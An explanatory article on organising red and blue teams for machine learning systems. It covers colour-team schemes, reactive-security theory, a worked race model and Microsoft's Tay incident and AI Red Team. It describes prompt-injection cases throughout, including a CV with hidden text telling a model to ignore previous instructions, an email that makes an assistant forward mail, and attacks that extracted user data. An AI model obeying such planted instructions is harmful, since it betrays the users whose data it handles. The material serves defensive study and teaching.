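# How teams are organised to attack and defend machine learning systems

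## Who attacks, who defends and how their speed is measured

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission so that the owner learns where it is weak. The people or programs that attack form the red team. The blue team detects attacks, responds to them and builds the system's defences. Armies first divided their exercises this way, and network-security departments followed. Companies that run machine learning systems have now adopted these terms, though often without having a blue team.

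Such a company can wait for a real attack before acting, attack each new version itself before release, or keep a red team working all year. The choice affects how long a weakness or an attack goes unnoticed and what sort of countermeasure the company ends up with.

### What there is to attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), which summarises a workshop of security specialists, researchers, lawyers and officials, uses "model" only for the parameters, the large set of numbers that training produces. It uses "AI system" for the model together with everything around it, such as the sensors, the hardware and the software that prepares the inputs. The chip maker NVIDIA, which has its own red team, also includes the machinery used to build the model, such as the store of training data. For an assistant built on a language model (a model that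 produces text piece by piece), the parts that matter are usually the model, the data it draws on, the tools it can operate, the filters that check what goes in and out, and the monitoring that records what happened. NVIDIA warns that the parts of such systems tend to be tightly integrated, so a breach in one is likely to affect others.

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a language model to break its safety rules. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in content a model reads, meant to make it do something other than what its user asked. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate can attack the model just by submitting a CV with hidden text telling it to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV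 for interview.

TensorFlow, a software library for building models, has had buffer overflows, a common programming mistake in which data spills into memory where it does not belong. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, think the existing routine of bug reports and patches can handle such weaknesses in ordinary code. They call it a fix when a patch removes the vulnerable code or the owner retires the system, and a mitigation when the weakness remains but its impact is reduced.

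A model's weaknesses arise from the interaction between its training data and training algorithm, and developers often cannot predict them before training ends. Developers may have to retrain the model to fix a weakness, because there is no vulnerable line of code to delete. Musser and colleagues warn that retraining can be expensive, can make the model worse at its ordinary tasks, and may not be feasible. They expect owners to leave more systems online with known weaknesses, and to put more effort into mitigation, than they would with other software.

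Adversarial training retrains a model on attacks so that it resists them. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists it as one of only three classes of defence that have proved resilient against doctored inputs to classifiers. It takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on clean data.

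The other route is to leave the model unchanged and put a separate defence in front of it. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) recommends this because downstream programs may expect a model's outputs to follow a particular distribution, so operators keep old versions running beside new ones, and exploitable weaknesses in the model often persist for long periods. Guarding an unchanged model with separate defence algorithms turned out to be more scalable and easier to adapt. However, Vassilev and colleagues note that detection systems built on language models are themselves open to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard. David C points out that a filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" does little good, because there are endless ways to say the same thing.

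David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can end that problem with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the typed text as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix, because they process both instructions and data as text to continue. He therefore advises developers to limit what a successful injection can do. For example, while an assistant is reading a stranger's email, it should have no more privileges than the stranger.

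### Red, blue and purple

The names "red team" and "blue team" come from the board game *Kriegsspiel*. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), the Prussian army adopted the game in 1812, using blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators attack classified systems to find what needed repair.

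The official American definitions still resemble a war game. In NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, the red team emulates an adversary, and the blue team defends against real or mock attacks over a significant period, under realistic operating conditions. A neutral white team referees. Purple teaming relaxes this separation by having attackers and defenders share methods and results during the exercise. In Packt's *Understanding purple team exercises*, the two groups emulate an adversary together, watch how the security controls perform and practise the response in real time.

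When people began applying the term to AI, they dropped much of this. Vassilev and colleagues define red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often by adversarial methods, and their definition does not include a blue team. Majumdar and colleagues complain that current practice concentrates on the model and neglects the system around it, and they want a dedicated blue team to work alongside the red one. Without defenders on watch, a test also cannot measure how quickly they would notice an attack.

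Kalin, Noever and Ciolino (2021), in *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development*, tried to carry the full set of colours over. They started from a colour wheel that security practitioners already used for software teams. Yellow builds, trains and deploys the model. Red attacks it and hands over a list of exploits that work on the current version. Blue knows the weaknesses and proposes solutions, which yellow then has to implement. Three further teams combine these colours:

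- Orange carries the attackers' knowledge to the builders. It teaches them about attacks and sets up processes for sturdier datasets and architectures. In a small organisation one person could do this.
- Purple works with red and blue. It turns each attack into a defensive strategy, and it can put together a standard set of attacks for testing new models.
- Green builds the defences into the model during development. Before a release it judges the risks that remain. If a fix would cost too much performance, the attack goes to a review board as an open risk.

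People may belong to more than one team. The scheme calls for monitoring incoming data after release for ordinary drift and signs of attack. Kalin and colleagues say that a security patch may look a lot like a new model.

Kalin and colleagues propose this scheme but do not test it by comparing a model built with colour teams to one built without them, and they report no counts of weaknesses found or days saved. They suspect that the yellow team is the slowest, but call the point theoretical and leave modelling each team's steps to future work. The scheme is probably most useful as a list of handovers between teams. The red team can finish an attack in an afternoon, but the weakness will remain until the yellow team has time for training. In practice, the roles also overlap in ways the colour wheel does not show.

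### Three designs

Organisations that staff their teams the same way may still attack and defend at different times. In a reactive design, defensive work starts after someone observes a real attack or failure. In a periodic test before release, the organisation attacks each new version for a limited time. In a continuous exercise, a team repeatedly attacks a live system or a close copy of it and gives the results to the defenders. The copy must be a production-like system, with the same model, tools, filters and monitoring as the live one.

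| | Reactive design | Periodic test before release | Continuous exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work | An outside attacker, or a user who runs into the failure | The developer, when a release is due | The red team, under a standing mandate |
| What the attackers reach | The live system, with real users on it | A candidate version, sometimes only the model | The live system or a production-like system |
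| Who receives the result | The staff who handle incidents | The developers and those who approve the release | The blue team, during the exercise or soon after |
| Who can order a fix | Whoever may restrict the live service or switch it off | Whoever may hold back the release | The owner of the live service, unless the red team's mandate says otherwise |

The last row shows who holds the power to act by default, but an organisation can give it to someone else. Musser and colleagues leave open how organisations should choose between taking a vulnerable system offline and keeping it running with mitigations. Before a release, there is at least an occasion to make this choice, and the green team and review boards described by Kalin and colleagues fit at that stage. An incident also forces a decision. In a continuous exercise, however, a finding can arrive when no release is pending and no users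 are complaining, and it may wait unless someone has standing authority to act on it.

Tests before release have a different limit. Vassilev and colleagues stress that an evaluation measures weaknesses at one moment, and that the result can change when someone invents a new attack or the developer improves the model. They still think such tests are worthwhile, because closing off many lines of attack can demand more effort than some attackers will make. They suggest further evaluation after release to keep up with the changes. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, also want red teaming to run in cycles, especially when the application's structure changes. They consider manual attacks too slow and costly to repeat often, so a continuous exercise relies heavily on automation. A reactive design avoids most of that expense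 until the first attack, and under certain formal conditions a defender who waits does as well as one who plans ahead.

### From weakness to repair

An invented case shows how to measure the speed of any of these designs. A company gives its assistant access to the office mail on day 0. From then on, hidden text in an incoming message can make the assistant forward other people's mail to an outsider. Nobody tries this until day 40. The company notices on day 43 and cuts off the assistant's mail access on day 44. On day 60 it releases a version that withstands the attack. (The drawing is not to scale.)

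```
day 0                   day 40        day 43        day 44        day 60
weakness                first         company       company       counter-
exploitable             attack        notices       contains it   measure out
|-----------------------|-------------|-------------|-------------|
                        |--detection--|
|--------------discovery--------------|----------repair-----------|
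```

Detection time runs from the start of an attack to the moment the defender notices it, which is three days here. Discovery time runs from the moment a weakness becomes exploitable to the moment the defender learns of it, whether or not anyone has attacked, and is 43 days. Repair time runs from then to the release of a working countermeasure, and is 17 days. Discovery time and repair time add up to the whole life of the weakness, 60 days. Detection time is not added to this total, since it is already part of discovery time when an attack reveals the weakness.

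This company's discovery time consists of the 40 days before the first attack and the three days it took to detect it. Perfect monitoring would have saved at most three days, while a red team that found the hole on day 10 would have saved 33. If the first attacker had come on day 1 and the company had noticed only on day 43, nearly all of the delay would have been detection time, and the money would have been better spent on monitoring than on a red team.

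Containment limits the damage without repairing anything. Microsoft, for example, suspended its chatbot Tay after attackers corrupted it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), an interview study of 28 organisations, notes that suspension may not be possible everywhere, especially for models already running on devices outside the operator's data centres.

Real cases are messier than the drawing. The company may see mail leaving on day 43 but find the hidden text only on day 50. Detection time is still three days, but discovery time grows to 50 days and repair time shrinks to 10. The starting point may also be unknown. Some organisations update their models continuously with new data, and Musser and colleagues describe weaknesses in such models as highly ephemeral, so the release date of the affected version may be the best available stand-in for day 0. Repair time also covers several kinds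 of work. Spring and colleagues list report intake, analysis, coordination and disclosure alongside the response itself, so a repair time of two months may reflect a difficult retraining run or a delay in handling the report.

Suppose the same company tests before release instead. Its developers finish the first build with mail access on 1 March. On 8 March the red team plants hidden text in a test message, watches the assistant forward the mail and reports it the same afternoon. Discovery time is seven days, counted from the build. It would be negative if counted from the release, so the starting point should be stated with the figure. There is no detection time, and it would be wrong to enter zero, because nobody was watching the test copy for intruders and the developers learned of the attack from the red team.

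Measuring detection time without a real intruder requires an attack on a live or production-like system, with monitoring switched on and a blue team on duty that does not know when the attack will come. Purple teaming can test whether an alarm goes off, but it cannot measure how long defenders would have taken to detect the attack on their own, because they already know what the attackers are doing.

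Detecting an attack on a model is also hard. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by the researcher Florian Tramèr that detecting doctored inputs is as difficult as building a classifier that resists them. Signs of an attack may appear sooner in the rest of the system. David C observes that attackers usually have to refine an injection over several tries, so a defender who logs failed tool calls may catch the early tries and detect the attack before it succeeds.

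### When a countermeasure counts as working

Repair time ends when defenders have a working countermeasure, but a countermeasure for a model can work to varying degrees. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under a stated test. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the rate applies to a single session and may differ in the next, so they suggest repeating the run and taking a rough figure. The rate also depends on which attacks are used. Testers should use attacks that concern banking on a bank's chatbot, and there is little use in comparing its rate with that of an unrelated application.

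A low success rate can also mislead when the attacker can retry without penalty. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1% and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are rarely independent because attackers learn from failures, which probably raises their chances further. Vassilev and colleagues also report a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it.

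An adaptive attack, one adjusted to the particular defence it faces, is a harder test, because a defence that stops last month's attacks may work only against those. Tramèr and colleagues, whose work the NIST taxonomy describes, designed adaptive attacks that bypassed 13 published defences for classifiers. In 2020, *Adversarial Machine Learning* raised the same difficulty for industry, where it was unclear how to check that a "patched" model performs as well as its predecessor without sharing its weaknesses. Adaptive attacks also affect how repair times are measured. If a company releases a filter after two days and an attacker gets past it on the third by rewording the attack, the company can report a repair time of two days only if it leaves adaptive attacks out of the test.

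## When a defender who waits for attacks can match one who plans ahead

When an attacker rewords an attack to get past a filter and the company updates the filter in response, security researchers call the back-and-forth an arms race. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) describes a reactive and a proactive version of this race for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories such as spam and legitimate mail.

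In the reactive arms race, the attacker studies the classifier and finds a way to evade it. The designer then analyses the new attacks and, if necessary, retrains the classifier on them or adds features that detect them. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, give the example of a filter that blocks mail containing the word "cheap". A spammer evades it by writing "che4p", and the designer retrains the filter on the new spam so that it blocks "che4p" too.

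A longer exchange began in 2005, when spammers started to put their text inside images. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) recount how designers responded with text-recognition software and signatures of known spam images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, and designers moved on to classifiers that used visual features. Image spam later declined, but the filters may not have been the only reason. Biggio and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that images also took spammers more time to make and more bandwidth to send.

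In the proactive arms race, designers simulate likely attacks before release, measure their effects, build countermeasures and repeat the process on the new design. Biggio, Fumera and Roli argue that this slows every later round of the reactive race, because attackers need more time, skill and resources to find a weakness. However, designers can only simulate the attackers they have thought of.

Biggio and Roli accept that reacting can sometimes work better than a purely proactive approach. They recommend detecting new attacks early, retraining often and having experts check the classifier's decisions. To catch attacks early, they suggest honeypots, which are online services that defenders leave vulnerable on purpose to collect samples of attacks. Benjamin Rubinstein, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, had already helped prove a mathematical result in favour of reacting.

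### Defence as a price on each step

In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) question the usual advice that security managers should plan ahead instead of responding to attacks. They consider a manager who cannot afford to repair every weakness and must decide where to spend.

An attack graph represents the organisation. Each vertex is a state of the system, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step from one state to another. An attack is a path through the graph from a fixed starting point, and the attacker collects a reward at every vertex along the way.

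The defender divides a budget B among the edges, putting an amount d(e) on edge e. Each edge also has an attack surface w(e), which measures how hard that step is to defend. Barth and colleagues compare it to the width of a hallway: a wider hallway takes more bricks to wall up to the same height. If the attacker takes path a against allocation d, then:

```
cost(a, d)       = sum of d(e) / w(e) over the edges e on the path
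payoff(a)        = sum of the rewards at the vertices on the path
return on attack = payoff(a) / cost(a, d)
```

Spending therefore makes a step more expensive for the attacker but never impossible. Barth and colleagues think this fits a manager's view, since people keep finding vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at a roughly constant rate. They acknowledge that a single patch works differently, because it has no effect until the defender has spent enough to deploy it. The defender aims to make the return on attack so low that attackers find something else to do.

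Their example is a small data centre. From the internet an attacker can reach a web server, and from there a database. The web server has a large attack surface (w = 1) and a reward of 1. The database has a simpler interface and so a smaller surface (w = 1/9), but its reward is 9. A budget of 2 reproduces the returns that Barth and colleagues report:

| Spent on web server | Spent on database | Return from taking the web server only | Return from taking both |
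|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 / 1 = 1 | 10 / (1 + 9) = 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 / 2 = 0.5 | 10 / 2 = 5 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 / 0, unlimited | 10 / 18 = 0.56 |

Defending only the database, where the valuable data is, leaves the web server undefended. Defending only the web server lets an attacker who gets through it take the database unopposed. Splitting the budget evenly between them is the best plan here, because no attack on it returns more than 1. Security staff call this layering defence in depth. If the web server held nothing of value, the best plan would put the whole budget on the database edge, the narrowest point on the way to the valuable data.

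### Shifting the budget after each attack

A planner needs to know the graph, the surfaces and the rewards to find the even split in advance. Barth and colleagues' reactive defender starts without knowing any of these. In each round, the defender sets an allocation, the attacker sees it and chooses a path, and the defender then learns which edges the attacker used and how large their surfaces are. The defender never learns the rewards. The attacker knows the defender's strategy and need not be rational.

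The defender follows a rule called the multiplicative update, which comes from online learning, the theory of making repeated decisions and adjusting them as results come in. It works as follows:

1. Before the first attack the defender knows of no edges and spends nothing.
2. After each attack, the defender adds 1/w(e) to a running score S(e) for every edge e on the attacker's path. Edges that are cheap to defend gain score faster.
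3. Each known edge gets a weight of (1/β) raised to the power S(e). After t attacks that have revealed n edges, 1/β equals 1 + √(2 ln n / (t + 1)).
4. The defender divides the budget among the known edges in proportion to their weights.

The number β controls how strongly the defender reacts. The defender puts nearly the whole budget on the edge with the highest score when β is close to 0, and spreads it almost evenly when β is close to 1. The formula moves β towards 1 as attacks accumulate, so each new attack shifts less of the budget than the one before.

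The data centre illustrates the rule. The proof requires every w to be at least 1, but the database's surface is only 1/9. Multiplying both surfaces and the budget by nine fixes this and leaves every cost unchanged. The web server's surface becomes 9, the database's becomes 1 and the budget becomes 18. Suppose the first attacker takes both machines while they are undefended, collecting 10 at no cost. The scores become 1/9 for the web server and 1 for the database, and with 1/β at about 1.83 the weights are 1.07 and 1.83. The defender therefore puts 37% of the budget on the web server and 63% on the database.

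Attacking the web server alone now returns 1.36, while attacking both machines returns 0.83, so an attacker who wants the best return attacks only the web server. The web server's score then rises to 2/9, its share of the budget rises to 40%, and the return from attacking it falls to 1.25. The defender has begun to move towards the even split without knowing what either machine is worth.

### What the theorems guarantee

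Regret, in online learning, is how much worse a learner did than the best fixed choice in hindsight. Barth and colleagues first prove a bound on regret measured in the attacker's profit, which is payoff minus cost. After T attacks on a graph with |E| edges, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender exceeds the average profit against any fixed allocation by at most

```
B × √( ln|E| / (2T) )  +  B × ( ln|E| + average of 1/w ) / T
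```

For a graph with ten edges, each with a surface of 1, the gap is at most 14% of the budget after 100 attacks and about 1% after 10,000.

The proof starts with a defender who knows every edge from the start, for whom the bound follows from an existing theorem about the multiplicative update. Barth and colleagues then add the extra loss from not knowing the edges. An unknown edge can surprise the defender only once, because the attack that uses it reveals it. The better-informed defender would have allocated at most B/|E| to that edge. Adding up these losses over all the edges gives B times the average of 1/w. This total is incurred only once, so the loss per attack approaches zero as the number of attacks grows.

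The other main theorem concerns return on attack. For any ε > 0, the attacker's total return against the reactive defender is at most 1 + ε times the total return against the best fixed plan, provided the game lasts long enough. Both defenders face the same sequence of attacks, so the payoffs cancel and the comparison depends only on the attacker's costs. The theorem covers every fixed plan, including the one with the lowest worst-case return, so the reactive defender also gets close to that plan's guarantee, even if attackers would have behaved differently against it.

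"Long enough" can be very long. Writing W for the combined surface of the edges that leave the starting point, the theorem holds once

```
T ≥ 84.5 × (1 + 1/ε)² × W² × ln|E|
```

After about 19,000 attacks on the data centre, where W = 9 after rescaling, the theorem guarantees that the attacker's return is at most double what the best fixed plan would allow. Guaranteeing a return within 10% of that plan's takes about 574,000 attacks. These numbers are sufficient against any attacker, and the defender would probably do well much sooner against most. For small ε, halving it requires about four times as many attacks. The paper's introduction gives the number of rounds as at least order 1/ε, but both the theorem and the lower bound in the appendix indicate order 1/ε².

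That lower bound comes from an attacker who tosses a coin each round to choose between two parallel edges that lead to the same prize. Each edge has a surface of 1, and the defender's budget is 1. However a reactive defender splits the budget, the attacker's expected cost is one half per round, or 50 over 100 rounds. By chance, one edge will come up more often than the other, about 54 times on average. A planner who knew in advance which edge that would be could put the whole budget on it and inflict a cost of about 54. No reactive rule can close this gap any faster, because past tosses contain no information about the next one.

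### When the planner guesses wrong

The planner in these theorems knows the whole system. Real planners have to guess, and Barth and colleagues show how much a wrong guess can help the attacker. In one of their graphs, eight equally exposed targets surround the starting point, and only one has any value. A planner who does not know which one can do no better than split the budget equally. The attacker's return is then eight times what it would be against a planner who knew. The reactive defender finds the valuable target by watching where attackers go.

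A planner can also misjudge what attackers want. Suppose a company with a budget of 9 has a headquarters worth 10 to an attacker and a satellite office worth 1, each with an attack surface of 1. If attackers care about profit, the best plan spends the whole budget on the headquarters, which leaves attackers a profit of 1 at either site. If they care about return on attack, the same plan is very poor because the satellite office costs nothing to attack. The reactive defender uses the same multiplicative update in both cases, so it does not have to decide which kind of attacker to expect.

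Another of their examples is closer to everyday red-team work. A software vendor tests its own product and finds five equally severe vulnerabilities. A planner would give each the same attention, while a reactive defender might put more into the one attackers are using. A red team has the same difficulty when it ranks its findings, since what its members can easily exploit may not be what outsiders attack.

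### Where the conditions hold

A defender who waits can match one who plans ahead only if no single attack is ruinous. In the data centre example, the first attacker empties the database at no cost, and the defender makes up for the loss over thousands of later rounds. Barth and colleagues have in mind losses that a business can survive, such as stolen credit card numbers. They accept that reacting is a poor defence against catastrophe, because the defender gets no later round in which to apply what it learned. For example, an attacker who copies the parameters of a valuable model needs to succeed only once.

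The defender must also be able to shift its budget freely. Barth and colleagues give the example of moving security staff from firewall rules to database access controls. For a machine learning system, tightening a filter or removing one of an assistant's tools is probably flexible enough. Retraining is much less so, given the warnings from Musser and colleagues about its cost and side effects. A company that can respond to an attack only by retraining cannot follow the rule at the speed the theorem assumes.

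Finally, the defender has to see the attacks. The game reveals the attacker's whole path after every round, but in practice a defender needs good logs and someone to read them. If hidden text in an email makes an assistant forward a file and nobody notices, the score of that edge stays the same and the defender does not shift any budget to it. Barth and colleagues therefore advise managers to buy monitoring tools and to build a testing lab that can get patches out quickly. They also warn against overreacting to the latest attack and suggest discounting older attacks exponentially, although the rule they analyse adds every attack to the score at full value.

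The way the graph treats attack costs raises another doubt about whether it fits language models. In the graph, an attacker incurs a cost every time they use an edge. Once someone has posted a jailbreak online, the next user can repeat it with almost no effort until the developer responds. The graph would still be a reasonable picture if a defender who had seen one jailbreak could make all its close variants harder to use. Anthropic's experiments with the first observed jailbreaks tested this.

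The choice of rival limits the result even more. Barth and colleagues compare their reactive defender with a planner who knows everything about the system but commits to one allocation for the whole game. They say the result is much the same if the planner can revise the allocation a fixed number of times, but omit the details for lack of space. The red team in a continuous exercise starts out knowing much less than this planner, but it keeps finding weaknesses, and the defenders can move money after every finding. Nobody in the game can discover an edge by testing it, so the theorems cannot show whether waiting is as good as having a permanent red team.

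A defender could also combine the two approaches by adding the red team's attacks to the scores along with the real ones. Outsiders would then lose their undefended first attack on any new edges the red team found first. But the defender might spend too much of the budget on the red team's favourite methods, so it would make sense to give real attacks more weight.

### What late detection costs

In Barth and colleagues' game, the defender learns about each attack before the next one starts. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, study what happens when results arrive late. Suppose that without delay a learner's total regret after n rounds is at most f(n). If every result arrives τ rounds late, the bound becomes

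```
(τ + 1) × f( n / (τ + 1) )
```

The formula comes from running τ + 1 separate copies of the algorithm in rotation. By the time a copy's turn comes round again, the result of its last decision has arrived, so each copy runs as if there were no delay. But each copy is used in only one round in every τ + 1, and it learns nothing from the other copies.

When f(n) grows with the square root of n, as the main term of the profit bound does, the delay multiplies total regret by √(τ + 1). A defender who learns of each attack three attacks late has twice the regret and needs four times as many attacks to reach the same average regret. In the ten-edge example, the main term after 100 attacks rises from about 11% of the budget to about 21%. Unknown edges also do more damage, since an attacker can use a new one four times before the defender knows it exists.

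Joulani and colleagues find that delayed feedback does much less damage when the environment is random rather than hostile. If each round is an independent draw from the same distribution, a delay adds to the regret rather than multiplying it, and old results are still a good guide to what comes next. A hostile opponent can change its behaviour just as the results arrive, so the learner is always preparing for behaviour that has already stopped.

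The delay τ is measured in attacks, not days. If a company takes three days to notice an attack and someone attacks once a month, each result arrives before the next attack, so the delay does not increase regret in this model. At 100 attacks a day, the same three days put the defender 300 attacks behind, which multiplies regret by about 17. For delays that vary, Joulani and colleagues base their bound on the largest number of results outstanding at any one time. For a security team, that would be the largest backlog of attacks it has not yet noticed, which permanently includes any attack that nobody ever notices.

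Joulani and colleagues assume that delays do not depend on what the learner does, but an intruder who covers their tracks breaks that assumption. *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2025) allows an opponent who adapts to the learner to choose the delays as well. The learner sees some information about the situation, picks one of K actions and finds out only how that action turned out. The resulting regret bound has one term for ordinary learning and another that grows with the square root of the total delay D multiplied by the longest single delay. Learning therefore remains possible against such an opponent, but the guarantee weakens the longer the opponent can stay hidden. The factor for the longest delay is probably an artefact of the proof, and removing it is an open problem.

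### A race between attackers and testers

None of these results includes a red team, so the race model below illustrates what one might add. The model and its numbers are invented.

A weakness becomes exploitable on day 0. Attackers find it at a constant rate a per day, and the company's own testers find it at rate r. Once attackers have started using the weakness, monitoring detects them at rate m, and the testers may still come across it independently. From the day the company learns of the weakness by either route, repair takes F days. Exposed time is the number of days on which attackers know of the weakness and can still use it. Its expected value is

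```
a/(a+r) × ( 1/(m+r) + F )
    +  r/(a+r) × ( F − (1 − e^(−aF)) / a )
```

The first line covers the case where attackers find the weakness before testers do, which happens with probability a/(a+r). They can then exploit it until monitoring or testers discover it, after 1/(m+r) days on average, and for another F days during the repair. The second line covers the case where testers find it first. Attackers can then benefit only if they find the weakness before the repair is finished.

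Suppose attackers take 60 days on average to find the weakness (a = 1/60), monitoring takes 8 days to detect them (m = 1/8), and repair takes 2 days. With no testers, expected exposed time is 8 + 2 = 10 days. If testers take 20 days on average to find the weakness (r = 1/20), they find it before attackers do three times out of four, and expected exposed time drops to about 1.95 days. Average discovery time falls from 68 days to about 16.

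| Change to the assumptions | No testers | Testers who need 20 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | 1.95 days |
| Testers can find only half of the weaknesses | 10 days | 6.0 days |
| Monitoring notices attackers in 4 days, not 8 | 6 days | 1.4 days |
| Attackers need 2 days to find the weakness, not 60 | 10 days | 7.1 days |
| Repair takes 30 days, not 2 | 38 days | 13.7 days |

The benefit depends heavily on which weaknesses the testers can find. If they cannot find half of them, the average rises to about 6 days, and the weaknesses they miss account for 84% of the exposed time. A company with no testers could reach the same 6 days by halving the time its monitoring takes. The true figure may be worse, since attackers have a strong incentive to look where the testers do not.

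When attackers are very fast, testers seldom find a weakness first. Testing still shortens exposure from 10 days to about 7, mostly because testers come across weaknesses that attackers are already using.

The model treats all weaknesses as equally harmful, assumes that every repair works, and leaves out the cost of testers and monitoring. The defender also learns nothing from one attack about the next, whereas the reactive defender in Barth and colleagues' game improves only by learning from attacks.

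Slow repair can cancel out the advantage of a red team. When a fix takes 30 days, as it might if it required retraining, the company with testers is exposed for an expected 13.7 days, compared with 10 days for a company that has no testers but can repair a weakness in 2 days.

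## Microsoft from the withdrawal of Tay to a central red team

Attackers corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within hours of its release in March 2016, although the company had prepared it for abuse. In the race model, testers seldom beat attackers that fast, but testing before release gives them a head start. Microsoft now has a central team that attacks its most important AI products.

### Tay's first day

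Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit put the chatbot Tay on Twitter on Wednesday 23 March (Vanian, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, 2016). According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Microsoft promised on the bot's website that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research arm, published an apology that Friday, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack" (quoted in The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, 2016). He also pointed to XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot that already had 40 million users in China, according to PCWorld. But experience with ordinary users, even in large numbers, is weak evidence of what a hostile crowd will try.

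Users could get Tay to post whatever they wanted by tweeting "repeat after me" at it, followed by the text. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay was repeating other people's abuse within hours and went on to write offensive posts of its own. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) also covered the bot's turn to racism. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users. Microsoft took Tay offline within 24 hours of the launch.

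Attackers arrived almost as soon as Tay became exploitable, so detection time and discovery time were nearly the same, both under a day. Microsoft's monitoring may have contributed little to the quick detection, because Tay posted in public, where any reader could report the problem. When an assistant leaks mail in private, no public readers can alert its owner.

Microsoft withdrew Tay in less than a day, but a week after the launch it still had no working countermeasure. Lee said that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent, and according to the News-Letter, Microsoft's engineers managed to stop the racist and sexist remarks. On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put the bot back on Twitter while testing it. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, it posted about drugs this time, and Microsoft shut it down again.

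### A central team that leaves repairs to others

Microsoft formed its AI Red Team in 2018 from its existing red-team groups. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team at first looked for ordinary security holes and for doctored inputs that fool classifiers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and Microsoft put a language model into its Bing search engine in February 2023, the team spent more of its time on harmful content, while continuing to test for security. Between 2021 and October 2024, it carried out over 80 operations covering more than 100 products.

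The team is separate from the groups that build the products. It works with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI to define kinds of harmful content, and leaves standard safety benchmarks to partner teams. It is fairly small, and a 2024 paper on the safety of Microsoft's Phi-3 models credits 17 people from the AI Red Team and 12 from the team that trained the models. The red team brings in specialists when it cannot judge an output itself, for example in medicine.

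Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the red team only identifies risks and leaves mitigations to the product teams, which have the resources to develop them. This probably helps the red team stay independent, since its members never have to assess their own fixes, but another team's schedule then determines how long fixes take.

The red team describes every attack in the same five parts, which Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate with an assistant that summarises email:

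| Part | What it covers | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | The email assistant |
| Actor | The person whom the red team imitates | A scammer |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods and the exact steps | Sending an email with hidden instructions to show a malicious link |
| Weakness | What makes the attack possible | The model struggles to tell instructions from data |
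| Impact | The harm that follows | The user clicks, and the attacker steals data or installs malware |

The user that testers imitate need not be hostile. In one operation, the testers posed as people in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. In another, they asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary with a boss, without stating anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who was not looking for it.

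They advise testers to start with the impact and work backwards to the attacks that could cause it. This saves effort because some attacks require capabilities that a given model lacks. For example, hiding instructions in base64, a way of encoding text, is of little use against a small model that cannot decode it.

The red team also found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones. One model that accepts both images and text usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when testers wrote the same kind of request across an image. Other attacks combined several steps. In one that a test of the model alone would have missed, the testers used prompt injections in a less common language to discover an application's internal functions, planted instructions that made it write a script to run them, and then ran the script to extract private user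 data.

Some of the weaknesses had little to do with AI. A video-processing service used an outdated version of the video software FFmpeg. An attacker could upload a malicious file to make the service send requests to internal resources. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. This is the only one of the paper's five case studies with a completed repair, and Bullwinkel and colleagues do not say when the weakness was found or fixed. The paper is therefore good evidence that the team finds many kinds of weaknesses, but not of how quickly Microsoft repairs them.

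### Breaking and retraining Phi-3

Bullwinkel and colleagues do not expect any AI system to become unbreakable. Like the defender in Barth and colleagues' game, they want to make attacks cost more than attackers gain from them. They think repeated rounds of attack and defence may do this better than a single round of red teaming, partly because a fix can introduce new risks.

Microsoft tried repeated rounds on Phi-3, a family of small language models that it released in April 2024. The smallest can run on a phone. Anyone can download the models, so Microsoft could not withdraw them as it withdrew Tay, which made repairs before release more important. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, call their method a "break-fix" cycle:

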